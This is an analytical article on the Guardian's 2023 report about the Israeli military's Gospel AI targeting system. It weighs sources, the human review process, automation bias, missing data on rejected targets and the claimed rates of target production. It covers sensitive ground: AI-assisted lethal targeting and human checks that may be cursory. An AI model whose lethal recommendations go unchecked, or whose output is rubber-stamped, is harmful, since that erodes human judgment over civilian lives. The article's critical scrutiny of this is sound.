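# The Guardian's December 2023 report on the Israeli military's "Gospel" targeting system

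## What the report was and where its claims came from

On 1 December 2023 the Guardian, a British newspaper, published "'The Gospel': how Israel uses AI to select bombing targets in Gaza", by Harry Davies, Bethan McKernan and Dan Sabbagh. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, is an artificial intelligence system that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) uses to recommend targets in the Gaza Strip, mainly buildings and other structures, to human analysts. The report drew on testimony that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham had gathered. His investigation of the same bombing campaign, *A mass assassination factory*, had appeared the day before in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication that carried out the investigation with its Hebrew sister outlet, Local Call.

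The war was then nearly eight weeks old. On 7 October Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed roughly 1,200 people, by the Israeli government's count. The attackers took about 240 hostages. Israel responded with an air campaign and then a ground invasion. By the start of a truce in late November, the authorities in Gaza had counted 14,800 dead. The truce broke down on the day the Guardian's report appeared, and within two weeks the air force had hit more than 3,500 further sites, Brumfiel (2023) reported in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* for the American broadcaster NPR.

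Israel had used AI to find targets before. After its eleven-day war with Hamas in May 2021, a military intelligence official told the Jerusalem Post that Israel had just won its first "AI war", using machine learning systems that sifted data and produced targets. The Conversation recalled the remark in 2024. The IDF (2024) has since confirmed, on a web page about its data technologies, that it first used Habsora in an operation in 2021.

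### Why the military set up a unit for targets

The Gospel's users work in the targets administrative division, a unit of the IDF's intelligence directorate also translated as the Directorate of Targets or Targeting Directorate. The military formed it in 2019 to address a shortage of targets. An air campaign of this kind draws on a target bank, the stock of sites that intelligence staff have prepared for attack, and in earlier wars the air force struck everything in the bank within a few weeks. *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary by Noah Sylvia for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the air force then had no known targets left to strike. The new division was meant to fill the bank before the next war.

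Aviv Kochavi ordered the unit's creation when he became the IDF's chief of staff. IsraelDefense's *IDF Intelligence Launches New Targeting Center* (2019) reports that the head of military intelligence, Major General Tamir Hayman, opened its targeting center at the Glilot base that March, about a month after work there had begun. The division was meant to bring together every unit that looks for targets and help them find targets faster, starting with Gaza. Machine learning was part of the plan from the start, so officers did not add it under the pressure of the later war. Hayman also told the audience that the center had to deliver quality along with quantity, but a former intelligence officer later told Abraham that the emphasis was on quantity.

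The target shortage seems to have continued after the division was founded. Intelligence personnel told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks of the 2014 war, and again after ten days in 2021, when the division was two years old. But Kochavi described the 2021 war as the division's first success. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though both could be right if pilots used up targets faster than the division could supply them.

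The best public figure for the unit's size is Kochavi's "hundreds of officers and soldiers". *AI picks targets in Gaza war*, by the technology journalist Marco van der Hoeven, paraphrases the military's description of the staff as regular and reservist soldiers with skills in decoding, cyber operations and research, who work with the intelligence arms of the air force, the navy and the Southern Command, the regional headquarters responsible for Gaza. Brumfiel found from posts on the IDF's website that another part of military intelligence, the signals intelligence branch Unit 8200, developed the Gospel. The military otherwise keeps the division's activities classified, though Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, an otherwise admiring report from early November 2023, says the scope of the war caught the division off guard because military intelligence had never rehearsed an all-out war against Hamas,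 even in mock drills. The unit has since grown, according to Ynetnews' *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran*.

### What the military and its former chief had already disclosed

Much of what the Guardian reported was already public. On 2 November 2023, the IDF posted a short statement on its website about the division's work in the war. In it, the IDF said the Gospel used automatic tools to "produce targets at a fast pace", and that its output was a recommendation, which a human analyst then checked. The IDF also quoted an unnamed senior intelligence official, who promised great damage to the enemy and minimal harm to people not involved in the fighting.

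That statement is good evidence of the Gospel's existence and purpose, because the IDF had no obvious reason to invent an AI system or to exaggerate how mechanical its targeting was. It is weak evidence on civilian harm, because the IDF was describing its own conduct in wartime and gave no figures by which a reader could check its promise. Brumfiel asked the military about the Gospel and got no direct response.

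News outlets differed on the official number of targets and on whether those targets had been identified or struck. The Guardian reported that the division had identified more than 12,000 targets. The Times of Israel, relaying an IDF announcement from the same days, said the military had struck 12,000. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* attributed a figure of 11,000 struck to a senior intelligence official, and Ynetnews used "identified" in its headline and "striking" in its text. All four outlets were passing on what the military had told them that week, so their reports don't independently confirm the figure.

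Davies and colleagues took their description of the division as a machine, and the comparison of old and new rates of production, from an interview with Kochavi. Ynetnews published it in June 2023, some months after he left office and before the war, as *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. Most of the long interview is about the Palestinian uprising of the early 2000s, with only a few lines about the division near the end. Kochavi was in a position to know, but he was also praising a unit he had founded, and he told the interviewer with some relish that the 2021 war had proved wrong a general who doubted that AI could win wars. He had made the same general case in a conference speech while in office, crediting AI with speeding up the production of targets. JNS covered that speech in *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did in a year’*.

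The Guardian misquotes Kochavi as calling the division a machine that "produces" vast amounts of data. The word should be "processes", which appears in both Ynetnews's English text and +972's translation and is the only one of the two that makes sense here.

### How +972 and Local Call built their investigation

Abraham interviewed seven people who worked in Israeli intelligence or had done so in the past. Among them were staff of military intelligence and the air force who had taken part in operations in Gaza. They talked on condition of anonymity. He also drew on testimony, data and documentation from Palestinians in Gaza, and on official statements from the IDF and other Israeli bodies.

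His account of "power targets", the army's term for high-rises and public buildings, is typical of how he combined sources. The IDF's spokesperson said that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days were power targets. Three intelligence sources who had helped plan or carry out such strikes in the past said the aim was to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. Residents of Gaza described buildings that came down without warning while people were inside. His account of the Gospel, however, relies almost entirely on the intelligence sources for anything beyond the official statement, because survivors of an air strike cannot know whether software first proposed the building as a target.

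Seven sources are few for claims this serious, and not all of them spoke to every point. Five confirmed that target files record how many civilians a strike on a private home may kill. One person, who had served in the division, said work there was "like a factory", and a former intelligence officer used the phrase "mass assassination factory". Several spoke mainly from experience of earlier wars and inferred what had changed since. They may still be right, but the testimony is therefore stronger evidence of how the division was built to work than of what its staff did in October and November 2023.

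Abraham's argument was also broader than most readers understood. He named three causes of the destruction: permission to bomb targets that were not distinctly military, looser limits on civilian casualties, and the AI system. The Guardian put the AI system in its headline. The IDF told +972 Magazine that it attacks military targets and not civilians, but did not answer questions about particular strikes.

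### Which claims rest on whom

Davies and colleagues also did their own reporting. A former senior Israeli military source told them how operatives estimate the number of civilians still in a building. Two named experts assessed the risks: Marta Bo, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and Richard Moyes, who heads Article 36, a group that campaigns to reduce harm from weapons. Both were commenting on what tends to happen when people rely on such tools, and neither claimed inside knowledge of the Gospel. The main claims are grouped below.

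| Claim in the Guardian's report | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|
| The IDF uses an AI system called the Gospel to produce targets quickly | The IDF's statement of 2 November; +972 Magazine's sources agreed |
| The division had identified more than 12,000 targets by early November | The IDF |
| The division has hundreds of staff and far outpaces earlier methods | Kochavi, in his interview with Ynetnews |
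| The Gospel recommended attacks on the private homes of suspected militants | Sources who spoke to +972 and Local Call |
| Researchers knew in advance how many civilians a strike on a home was likely to kill | "Multiple sources" who spoke to the Guardian and to +972 and Local Call |
| An algorithm estimates how many civilians remain in a building | One former senior military source, to the Guardian |
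| The homes of junior Hamas members had become targets | One unnamed official, probably a +972 source |
| The division helped build a database of 30,000 to 40,000 suspected militants | Unnamed sources |
| Analysts may come to rely too much on the machine | Bo and Moyes |

The Guardian cited an official who had worked on targeting decisions in previous Gaza operations. The official said that the IDF had not previously bombed the homes of junior Hamas members, but believed that it now hit the houses of suspected operatives regardless of rank. Abraham had quoted a security official with the same background, who drew the same contrast and was equally tentative about current practice. They are most likely the same person. If so, the Guardian made the claim slightly stronger by omitting "regularly" from the official's statement to Abraham that "we did not regularly mark" such homes.

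When two outlets carry one person's testimony, a reader still has only one witness. If the official misremembered, or guessed wrong about a war in which he was not serving, both articles are wrong, and comparing them won't reveal the error. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks a claim is as likely true as false, and that a witness would be three times as likely to make it if it were true. Hearing that witness raises the probability to 75 per cent. A second witness of the same quality, with separate knowledge, would raise it to 90 per cent, but a second newspaper quoting the first witness would leave it at 75. When "+972", "Local Call" and "the Guardian" are all attached to a claim, readers can easily mistake one witness for three.

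If the Guardian's reporters met the official and checked his former post, their repeating his testimony gives readers more reason to believe that he exists and held the job, but not that he was right about the current war. The claim about expected civilian deaths has better support, because five people confirmed the contents of the files to Abraham and the Guardian wrote that sources had told it the same. The wording doesn't make clear whether those sources were other people or some of the same five.

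Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, sensibly treated the two outlets' reports as one set of allegations and compared it with the military's account. He was writing after the later reports on Lavender, a separate Israeli system that rates people. A former military lawyer named Cox objected beneath the article that Elliott had given too much credit to unnamed sources, who might or might not be well informed and unbiased. The IDF has likewise faulted the coverage for relying on "unidentified sources". The complaint has some force, since readers cannot judge the motives or access of people they cannot identify. But serving intelligence officers can hardly describe classified work under their own names, and the official the IDF quoted on minimal harm was also anonymous.

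Much of the later coverage goes back to the same few people. Brumfiel reported +972's central accusation and added that NPR had not independently verified it. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) drew on official statements, media reports, interviews with experts and journalists, and some previously unreported material that the Israeli military had published. The organisation could not document when or where the military was using the tools. It sent the IDF detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer by September.

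## How intelligence was said to become a target

The IDF has never published the Gospel's algorithm or a full list of its inputs. Outsiders have pieced the process together from the military's short descriptions, from a few named people who worked on Israeli targeting or attended briefings about it, and from unnamed intelligence staff. These sources broadly agree on the order of events. Sensors and informants supply data, other programs sort it, the Gospel recommends a target, an analyst reviews the recommendation, and an approved target goes to the forces. The sources disagree about how much the analyst does.

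### From raw data to a recommendation

Collection is the best documented step. The IDF lists satellite and aerial imagery, intercepted communications, human sources, sensors in the air and on the ground, enemy documents and open sources. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), which facilitates military cooperation between Israel and the United States, studied the May 2021 war. Its *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021) reports that drones, F-35 aircraft and seismic monitors along the border helped gather billions of pieces of intelligence over several years. Military intelligence then moved its material out of older systems into a single database that algorithms could process, and disbanded some units that performed badly or resisted the change.

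The Gospel does not necessarily use all the intelligence that Israel collects. Blaise Misztal, JINSA's vice president for policy, told Brumfiel that the inputs probably include phone messages, satellite images, drone footage and seismic readings. Dwoskin (2024) reported in the Washington Post investigation *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* that the IDF's intelligence division had briefed Misztal on its AI in 2021. His guess is therefore informed but not independent of the IDF.

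The main named source on how the data was sorted is Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University and former legal adviser to the IDF. He told Brumfiel that several AI programs aggregate and classify the data, and that the Gospel comes last and imitates what a group of intelligence officers used to do. The Washington Post's sources, more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, later described hundreds of predictive algorithms whose estimates fed into the Gospel, which analysts could query. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer said such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes.

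Sorting errors can carry over into the recommendations. The Washington Post reported that an internal audit found some programs for processing Arabic failed to recognize key slang. Hamas operatives often said "watermelon" to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish coded conversations from ones about fruit. It is unknown how often such errors led to wrong recommendations, because the IDF has published no error rate for the Gospel or its underlying programs.

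Descriptions of the Gospel's output vary. The Washington Post's sources described coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other military targets, while Mimran also included individual fighters. +972 Magazine's sources said the system recommended attacks on the private homes of suspected militants. The IDF now says only that it points analysts to "physical objects with greater potential of a military affiliation". A militant's home could fit that description, so the statement neither confirms nor rules out the allegation.

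The official wording has also become more modest. In November 2023 the IDF credited the Gospel with helping to produce targets quickly, in a release that The Washington Post describes as footage of exploding buildings set to dramatic music. In its current account, first posted in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF says that the system cannot select or generate targets on its own. Both descriptions could fit the same software, which the military had a motive to present as powerful in 2023 and as ordinary after months of criticism.

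### Review and approval

The IDF's formal rules do not allow anyone to rely on a suggestion from the Gospel alone. An analyst must examine the basis and validity of each suggestion, using the sources behind it and any others that are relevant. The analyst must then decide whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective, meaning that its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. An authorised intelligence officer has to approve the result. An operational commander, who is not one of the intelligence officers who identified the target, then decides whether to strike.

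This resembles the older procedure for adding to the target bank. According to The Washington Post, analysts had to confirm a finding with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. Mimran and another Israeli academic, Gal Dahan, whom Elliott cites, call the use of the AI tools a "very preliminary" part of targeting. They say closer analysis follows in a "target room", where legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers receive the recommendations. Mimran adds that lawyers and commanders sometimes send machine-proposed targets back. He does not say how often this happens, and the safeguard's value depends heavily on that rate.

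A source who had served in the targets administrative division told +972 Magazine that the staff prepared targets automatically, worked from a checklist and had no time to look deeply into any of them. The source also said that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". A former intelligence officer told the magazine that a person would go over the targets before each attack but need not spend much time on them.

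Both sources therefore accept that a person looked at the targets. Using a checklist doesn't prove carelessness, since pilots and surgeons use them to avoid mistakes, and the source did not explain what was on this one or whether failing an item ruled out a target. The measure of success is more worrying, because an analyst whose superiors count targets has a reason to approve a doubtful building and gains nothing by rejecting it.

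Estimates of how long staff spent reviewing each target vary widely. Abraham told the broadcaster France 24 in December 2023 that they often spent less than a minute. A year later The Washington Post reported that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or from Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. That range covers both cursory checks and real investigations, and one can't say what a typical review was like without knowing how many fell near each end. One intelligence officer told the Post that he had seen the IDF use AI to cut corners in targeting decisions, but the specific lapses in its account concern Lavender.

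After approval, a senior officer places the target in the bank. Brumfiel found in the IDF's post that the division can also send targets to the air force and navy, and to ground commanders through Pillar of Fire, an app on their military phones. Other software helps plan the raid itself. Sylvia (2025), in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, names one such program, Fire Factory, which the IDF first used in combat in 2021.

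In the Guardian's report, Richard Moyes of Article 36 warned that a commander who receives a computer-generated list of targets may not know how the computer produced it or be able to question it. He said this commander risks losing the ability to weigh the danger to civilians in any meaningful way. The Washington Post's sources later described a similar problem inside Israeli intelligence. An individual analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders reading the daily intelligence reports could not tell whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former senior official doubted that even the person preparing the report knew. The Post's sources were describing intelligence reports, and the file that a commander sees before approving a strike may contain more information.

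### What a "complete match" would prove

The IDF's November 2023 statement set a standard for the review. The goal, as quoted in NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel*, is "a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification performed by a person". This can be read as a safeguard under which nothing goes forward unless the software and the analyst agree. It can also be read as a goal for the engineers, to build software that reaches the same answers as an analyst. A former military official quoted by The Washington Post described the ambition that way, as training AI to imitate a targeting officer. A complete match would then mean that the software had copied the officers' mistakes as well as their skill.

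A match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's is a useful safeguard only if the analyst could have reached a different answer. In the Guardian's report, Marta Bo warned of automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. She said it can give a system too much influence over decisions that humans need to make. Human Rights Watch cites studies in which people kept trusting an automated output when other information contradicted it.

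An invented example shows how this can spoil the test. Suppose the software recommends 100 buildings, of which 80 are military. An analyst working independently recognises 90 per cent of the military buildings and wrongly approves 10 per cent of the others.

| How the analyst works (invented figures) | Matches with the software | Matched buildings that are not military |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every building without seeing the recommendation | 74 | 2 |
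| Accepts half on sight and judges the rest independently | 87 | 11 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 20 |

The less carefully analysts check the system's recommendations, the more often they will agree with them. An analyst who approved every recommendation would meet the IDF's goal of a complete match but catch none of the 20 errors.

Under the IDF's procedure, analysts see the system's recommendation first. The IDF says that they decide "after considering the suggestions by the system" and independently examining their basis. That examination may well be thorough, but it starts from the recommendation and partly from the sources the system used to produce it. Lack of time makes this worse, because an analyst with three minutes has little chance to look for an intercept or photograph that would count against the recommendation, and so ends up judging whether the evidence already on the screen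 looks reasonable.

Mimran, who vouches for the lawyers' checks, shares this concern. He told Brumfiel that analysts under pressure will be more likely to accept the software's recommendations whether or not they are correct. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who studies military technology, said that reviewers have less room to exercise judgement as the work speeds up. Both expectations are reasonable and fit what +972's sources described. But nobody has published a measurement of automation bias among the division's analysts, so its size there can only be inferred.

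### The missing records of rejected targets

JINSA credited AI and "man-machine teams" with making Israel's target files more detailed, accurate and timely in 2021 than in 2014. It also reported the most specific known flaw in the system, which was that the IDF lacked data for teaching its algorithms what is not a target. No one had kept a record of the intelligence that human analysts had examined and decided did not indicate a target. The finding is fairly credible because JINSA had no evident reason to invent a weakness in a programme it was praising.

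Another invented case shows the effect. Analysts look at 100 patches of farmland where the soil has been recently dug and covered. Twenty hide rocket launchers, and 80 are ordinary farm work. The analysts save the 20 and discard the rest. In the saved files, every launcher site has fresh digging and a cover, but software trained on those files has no data showing that the farm plots had them too. Given 100 similar patches, it may flag them all and be wrong about 80. If the analysts had kept the rejected cases, the software might have picked up a feature that separates the two groups, such as an irrigation pipe, and flagged far fewer patches.

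The loss affects testing as well as training. If the only confirmed examples are real targets, a program that flagged every field in Gaza would score 20 out of 20, because engineers can check how many of the targets the software finds but not how often it raises a false alarm.

Software can be trained without confirmed negatives through positive-unlabelled learning, in which an algorithm studies known examples of what it is looking for and then searches unlabelled data for things that resemble them. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably works this way, because Unit 8200's head of AI described using the method to find suspected militants in a February 2023 presentation. It acknowledges that less is known about the Gospel than about Lavender. JINSA's finding makes the inference somewhat more plausible, because the method suits an organisation that has kept its confirmed targets and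 discarded the rest. However, if the method's assumptions about what the unlabelled data contains are wrong, the software will treat ordinary buildings as suspicious.

JINSA was describing the system as it was in 2021. Misztal told Brumfiel in December 2023 that he hoped the IDF had since corrected the problem. It could have done so simply by saving each rejection from then on, but it hasn't said whether it did. Hurried review would still limit the benefit, because an analyst who rarely rejects anything supplies few examples of what is not a target.

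### Did the software create targets or point to places?

Noah Sylvia, in the first of two commentaries for RUSI, doubted that the Gospel did as much as the reports implied. To create targets, software would have to take in data in many formats, judge how relevant and reliable each item was, combine it with existing records and produce a profile fit for a strike, allegedly with an estimate of civilian deaths. Sylvia thought this would put it "miles beyond" any comparable system in military use. Commanders would distrust it and want several people to cross-check each result, which would use up much of the time saved. Sylvia therefore thought it more likely that the software found patterns in the intelligence and marked areas of interest, and that humans created the targets. Sylvia also noted that the IDF had not explained what happens when an analyst disagrees with the system's output.

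Sylvia's caution was sensible, and the IDF's current account closely resembles this version, but later reporting has weakened the technical argument. Sylvia imagined one program that did everything, whereas The Washington Post's sources described many narrow programs feeding a higher-level one. Existing software can find a certain fabric in a satellite photograph, and a large collection of such tools could produce a list of coordinates even if no single tool was extraordinary. The argument about distrust also rests on a prediction that commanders would be careful, and the testimony about checklists and quotas suggests otherwise.

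Sylvia's view has since changed. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the follow-up commentary of July 2024, says that later reports on systems such as Lavender challenged many of the earlier assumptions, and that the number of targets supports the view that people were not fully creating, or at least not thoroughly analysing, each one. By 2025 Sylvia held that no one could determine exactly what the systems do without access to them, but that media reports cast doubt on a careful, human-centred process. However, much of what changed Sylvia's mind concerned Lavender, which rates people, and hasty checks of those ratings are only indirect evidence of how buildings were checked.

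The number of targets is weaker evidence of hurried review than it seems. By the IDF's figure of 12,000 targets in the first 27 days of the war, the division handled about 440 a day. The Washington Post put its staff at about 300, working around the clock. If each person worked eight hours, they had 2,400 working hours a day, or more than five hours per target. Not all of them were analysts, they had other duties, and rejected recommendations took time too. But even a tenth of those hours would allow about half an hour per target, and some of the 12,000 probably came from files prepared before the war. The claim that reviews were hurried therefore has to rest mainly on what the staff said about their work.

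*Beyond The Headlines* (2024), a symposium article on the IDF's military AI, argues that the picture of a "factory" rests partly on misunderstandings of how the military functions. Outsiders may well have misread some things, but the comparison came from a person who had worked in the division, so outsiders' ignorance can't fully explain it.

The two accounts are also similar in that the software flags something and a person approves it. They differ in how much work the analyst does between those steps. If the Gospel supplies a location and an analyst spends two hours establishing what stands there, who uses it and whether it is a lawful target, the analyst has created the target. But the software has in effect created it if the analyst only glances at the location before approving it. The same program could be used either way, depending on how busy the analysts were that day.

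The IDF could settle much of this from its own records. Comparing a sample of the Gospel's raw recommendations with the finished target files would show how much people added. Logs of review times and rejections would show whether three minutes or five hours was more typical, and whether analysts became less strict in the first weeks of the war. The most direct test would be to add known civilian buildings to the recommendations and count how many the analysts approved. If they rejected nearly all of them, Sylvia's original view would look right, whereas a high approval rate would support +972's sources. The IDF has not published the records or any such test results.

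## How fast targets were produced

In a June 2023 interview with Ynetnews that the Guardian drew on, Aviv Kochavi said that the targets administrative division produced 100 new targets a day once it began operating in the May 2021 war, and that the military attacked half of them. He said the military had previously produced 50 targets in Gaza in a year. At 100 a day, the division would produce 36,500 in a year, or 730 times as many.

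The Guardian's wording follows Ynetnews's English text. +972 Magazine translated the same remark as "there were times in Gaza when we would create 50 targets per year", which makes 50 a low point. That reading fits the record better. The IDF struck more than 5,000 targets in the 2014 war, less than two years after its previous war in Gaza, and at 50 a year, preparing that many would have taken a century. Some of those targets were found during the fighting, and some files were probably old. Even so, the gap suggests that 50 was the figure for an unusually poor year or for only one kind of target. The Jerusalem Post, which visited the division's headquarters in spring 2023, gave the rate before 2019 as 10 targets in 10 days, or about 365 a year, though it did not say that all of them were in Gaza.

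Kochavi was also comparing a quiet year with a war. Armed groups are easier to find when they are fighting, because they come out to fire rockets and move between positions. In the IDF briefing that The Times of Israel reported in November 2023, a senior intelligence officer said that in war the enemy "behaves differently and creates new opportunities". Some of the increase would therefore have happened without any AI. Comparing new targets found per day in 2014 and in 2021 would be fairer, but Kochavi gave no wartime figure for the earlier period.

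### Other estimates of the gain in speed

Kochavi had made a much smaller claim seven months earlier, in the November 2022 speech that JNS covered. He said the military now produced a year's worth of targets in "a month or two, depending on the arena". Tal Mimran told Brumfiel that a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. He thought the Gospel and its associated systems could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days.

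Two other people have used the figure of 200. Colonel Yoav, who commands data science and AI in Unit 8200, told a Tel Aviv University conference in February 2023 that new digital methods had "helped produce 200 new target assets" in ten days of the 2021 war. He said this had at times taken almost a year, The Jerusalem Post reported. Liran Antebi, a senior researcher at the same university, made nearly the same comparison in Calcalist's *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world* and attributed it to the IDF.

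| Who made the comparison | Older rate | Newer rate | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, November 2022 | A year's targets in a year | The same number in one or two months | 6 to 12 times |
| The Jerusalem Post, November 2023 | 10 in 10 days | About 100 in 10 days | 10 times |
| Antebi | 200 in a year | 200 in 12 days | About 30 times |
| Yoav, February 2023 | 200 in almost a year | 200 in 10 days | About 35 times |
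| Mimran, December 2023 | 50 to 100 in 300 days | 200 in 10 to 12 days | 50 to 120 times |
| Kochavi, June 2023 | 50 in a year | 100 in a day | 730 times |

By every estimate, production became much faster, but the highest estimate is more than 100 times the lowest, and Kochavi gave both. The six estimates are also not all independent. Antebi was repeating the IDF's figure, and Mimran's 200 is so close to Yoav's figure that he may have got it from the same source.

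The figures differ partly because the speakers were counting different numbers of people. Mimran compared the software with 20 officers, whereas the division has about 300 staff. Working at the same pace as Mimran's 20, 300 staff would have produced between 2.5 and 5 targets a day without the software. The 17 to 20 a day that he credited to the system is only three to eight times that rate. This comparison understates the software's effect, since many of the 300 were not analysts, but it shows how much of the gain could come from extra staff.

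Software speeds up only part of the work. The Jerusalem Post also described an image search that took 30 minutes instead of a week, which is 80 times faster if the week had 40 working hours. But if an analyst then spends five hours checking the result, the whole job falls from 45 hours to five and a half, about eight times faster. With a three-minute check, it would be about 73 times faster. Reported review times ranged from three minutes to five hours, so the larger gains are plausible only if most checks were brief.

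### How many targets the Gospel found in 2021

At Kochavi's rate, the division would have produced about 1,100 targets in the 11 days of the 2021 war, and the military would have attacked about 550 of them, a little over a third of the 1,500 targets it struck. But Brumfiel, citing press reports, put the Gospel's contribution at around 200 targets.

Both numbers could be right, because Kochavi was describing the output of a whole division, not one program. The Gospel would then have supplied less than a fifth of the division's new targets. Brumfiel's article is less clear about whether Israel struck all 200 of the Gospel's targets. It describes them in one passage as "identified" by the system and in another as among the 1,500 targets that Israel struck. If the military attacked only half of them, in line with Kochavi's figure, the Gospel supplied about 7 per cent of the targets struck, rather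 than 13 per cent.

It is also doubtful that the Gospel produced the 200 targets. The figure probably comes from Yoav's talk, and the Jerusalem Post's account of the talk does not mention the Gospel. Yoav described a method that starts from a known group, works out its members' close personal connections, ranks the results and uses intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm. This method finds people, while the Gospel mainly recommends buildings. Ynet's account of the talk also mentions the 200 targets alongside a tool for picking out dangerous individuals from a larger pool. The 200 may have been a count for Unit 8200's technology in general that others later attributed to the Gospel.

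### Targets attacked in five wars

The IDF's figures for targets attacked are firmer, and +972 Magazine compared them across five wars. The daily rates below follow from its totals.

| War | Targets attacked | Days | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

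In 2023 the Israeli military attacked targets at about three times the 2021 rate and more than twice the rate of 2012, the fastest of the earlier wars. The campaign's length is harder to explain than its pace, because in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of worthwhile targets while attacking only 100 to 200 a day. In 2023 the military attacked at a much higher rate for five weeks and still had targets.

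The bombing was fastest at the start of the war. The IDF struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 537 a day, and its total as of 10 November implies about 410 a day over the next 30 days. By mid-December it was reporting up to 250 a day. The opening pace must have depended heavily on targets that the division had prepared before the war, though AI may have helped to find those too. The Washington Post's account fits this pattern and suggests that the Gospel did more to prolong the bombing than to start it. According to the Post, the IDF first drew on a database it had compiled over years, then turned to the Gospel when the target bank ran low. The system could quickly generate "hundreds of additional targets".

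### Why the Gospel's share of the strikes is unknown

Reports on the war often confuse four quantities: the targets the division identified, the targets the Gospel recommended, the targets the military attacked, and the bombs it dropped. The last two clearly differ in the figures for the first five days, when the IDF dropped 6,000 bombs on 2,687 targets, more than two per target on average.

Sources disagree over whether the 12,000 targets of early November had been identified or struck, and Just Security, an online forum on national security law, interpreted them as targets "completed" in the first 27 days of the war. Not all of them were new. Ynetnews reported that the division entered the war with several thousand targets, tripled its list and was producing about 150 a day. These figures are inconsistent, because 150 a day would have added about 4,000 targets in 27 days, while a list that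 tripled to 12,000 would have grown by 8,000.

The Times of Israel gives the lower number some support. It reported 1,200 new targets in roughly the first week of the ground offensive, or about 170 a day. The Jerusalem Post's report suggests a higher rate. It said 90 per cent of targets were generated and struck in real time, which would be nearly 370 a day if that share applied to all 11,000 targets in the report. But the 90 per cent may cover only the targets that came from the AI and the intelligence staff working together.

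If 150 a day is about right, the military was attacking targets nearly three times as fast as the division was producing them. Earlier in 2023, the officer in charge of the target bank had said that AI allowed the military, for the first time, to generate targets faster than it attacked them. This claim does not fit the first weeks of this war, though it may have been true of earlier, smaller operations.

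The count of targets attacked also has problems. The IDF's *Operational Update* (2023), which gives the total of 15,000, describes joint work by air, naval and ground forces, with infantry guiding some strikes, so the total is not a count of air strikes on buildings from the target bank. A Hebrew tally by the IDF (2023) for 4 December lists more than 17,300 "strategic targets" and, separately, more than 5,000 attacked in joint activity. If the two groups do not overlap, the total was already above 22,300, yet ten days later Brumfiel still reported the military's figure as more than 22,000. If the 17,300 includes the 5,000, the military would have had to attack some 4,700 targets in those ten days, or about 470 a day, nearly double the 250 a day it was then claiming.

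There is no public total of the Gospel's recommendations in this war. Even a total would not show how many strikes came from the system, because analysts rejected some recommendations and commanders may never have acted on others. Many strikes clearly began in other ways. Ynetnews described a case in which a sensor picked up an anti-tank squad as it aimed at Israeli troops, and a jet hit the squad within six minutes of detection. The article does not mention the Gospel. Other targets could have had two origins, if the software flagged a building that already had a file. The Washington Post's "hundreds" describes what the system could do quickly. It is not a count for the whole war, so it does not show that the Gospel produced only a small part of the 22,000.

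### Other reasons for the rise

The military's choice of targets changed as much as its technology did. +972 Magazine counted nine "power targets" in the 2021 war, all of them high-rises, against 1,329 in the first five days of the 2023 war. Without power targets, the military would have struck about 272 targets a day in those five days instead of 537. That is still twice the 2021 rate, but power targets account for about two-thirds of the increase since 2021. The calculation is rough, partly because the military seems to have used the label more broadly in 2023. The IDF counted 312 power targets in the Al-Furqan neighbourhood alone, which can hardly all have been high-rises.

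The number of such targets depends on what commanders will accept. One source who took part in earlier offensives said staff were told to find high-rises in which half a floor could be linked to Hamas. A former intelligence official said that every building in Gaza had something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wanted to make a high-rise into a target could. Analysts could produce a long list by that standard without AI.

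Looser rules on civilian harm also made more targets available immediately, with no new intelligence, because the target files already include expected civilian deaths and more of them fall within a higher limit. Another source told +972 that the military sometimes saved time by firing on a rough location taken from a mobile phone instead of finding a more exact one. The military also gave fewer warnings. Emptying a high-rise used to take two to three hours of phone calls, warning missiles and drone checks. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said that the air force no longer fired warning shots at roofs "where there is an enemy". The war was also far larger than those before it, with the declared aim of destroying Hamas altogether.

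Faster production and looser rules also reinforced each other, because the military could strike many junior fighters only if it had both permission to attack them and a quick way to find them. The Jerusalem Post gave the example of a vague report that a low-ranking fighter could be found near a small "green and orange wall". Before 2019 nobody would have followed it up, because the few available analysts were looking for senior commanders. Some people familiar with the IDF's practices told the Washington Post, in a passage quoted by All Israel News, that automation had enabled the military to accept more civilian deaths by making it easier to generate large numbers of targets, including low-level militants.

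The 2021 war offers a rough test of the software without the looser rules. The division was already using AI, but it marked few power targets, and the military still warned residents before bringing down high-rises. The military attacked fewer targets a day than in 2012, before the division existed. This suggests that AI alone did not raise the rate of attack, but the evidence is limited because the Gospel was new in 2021 and may have supplied only a small share of the targets.

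## What the report said about civilian deaths, and what emerged later

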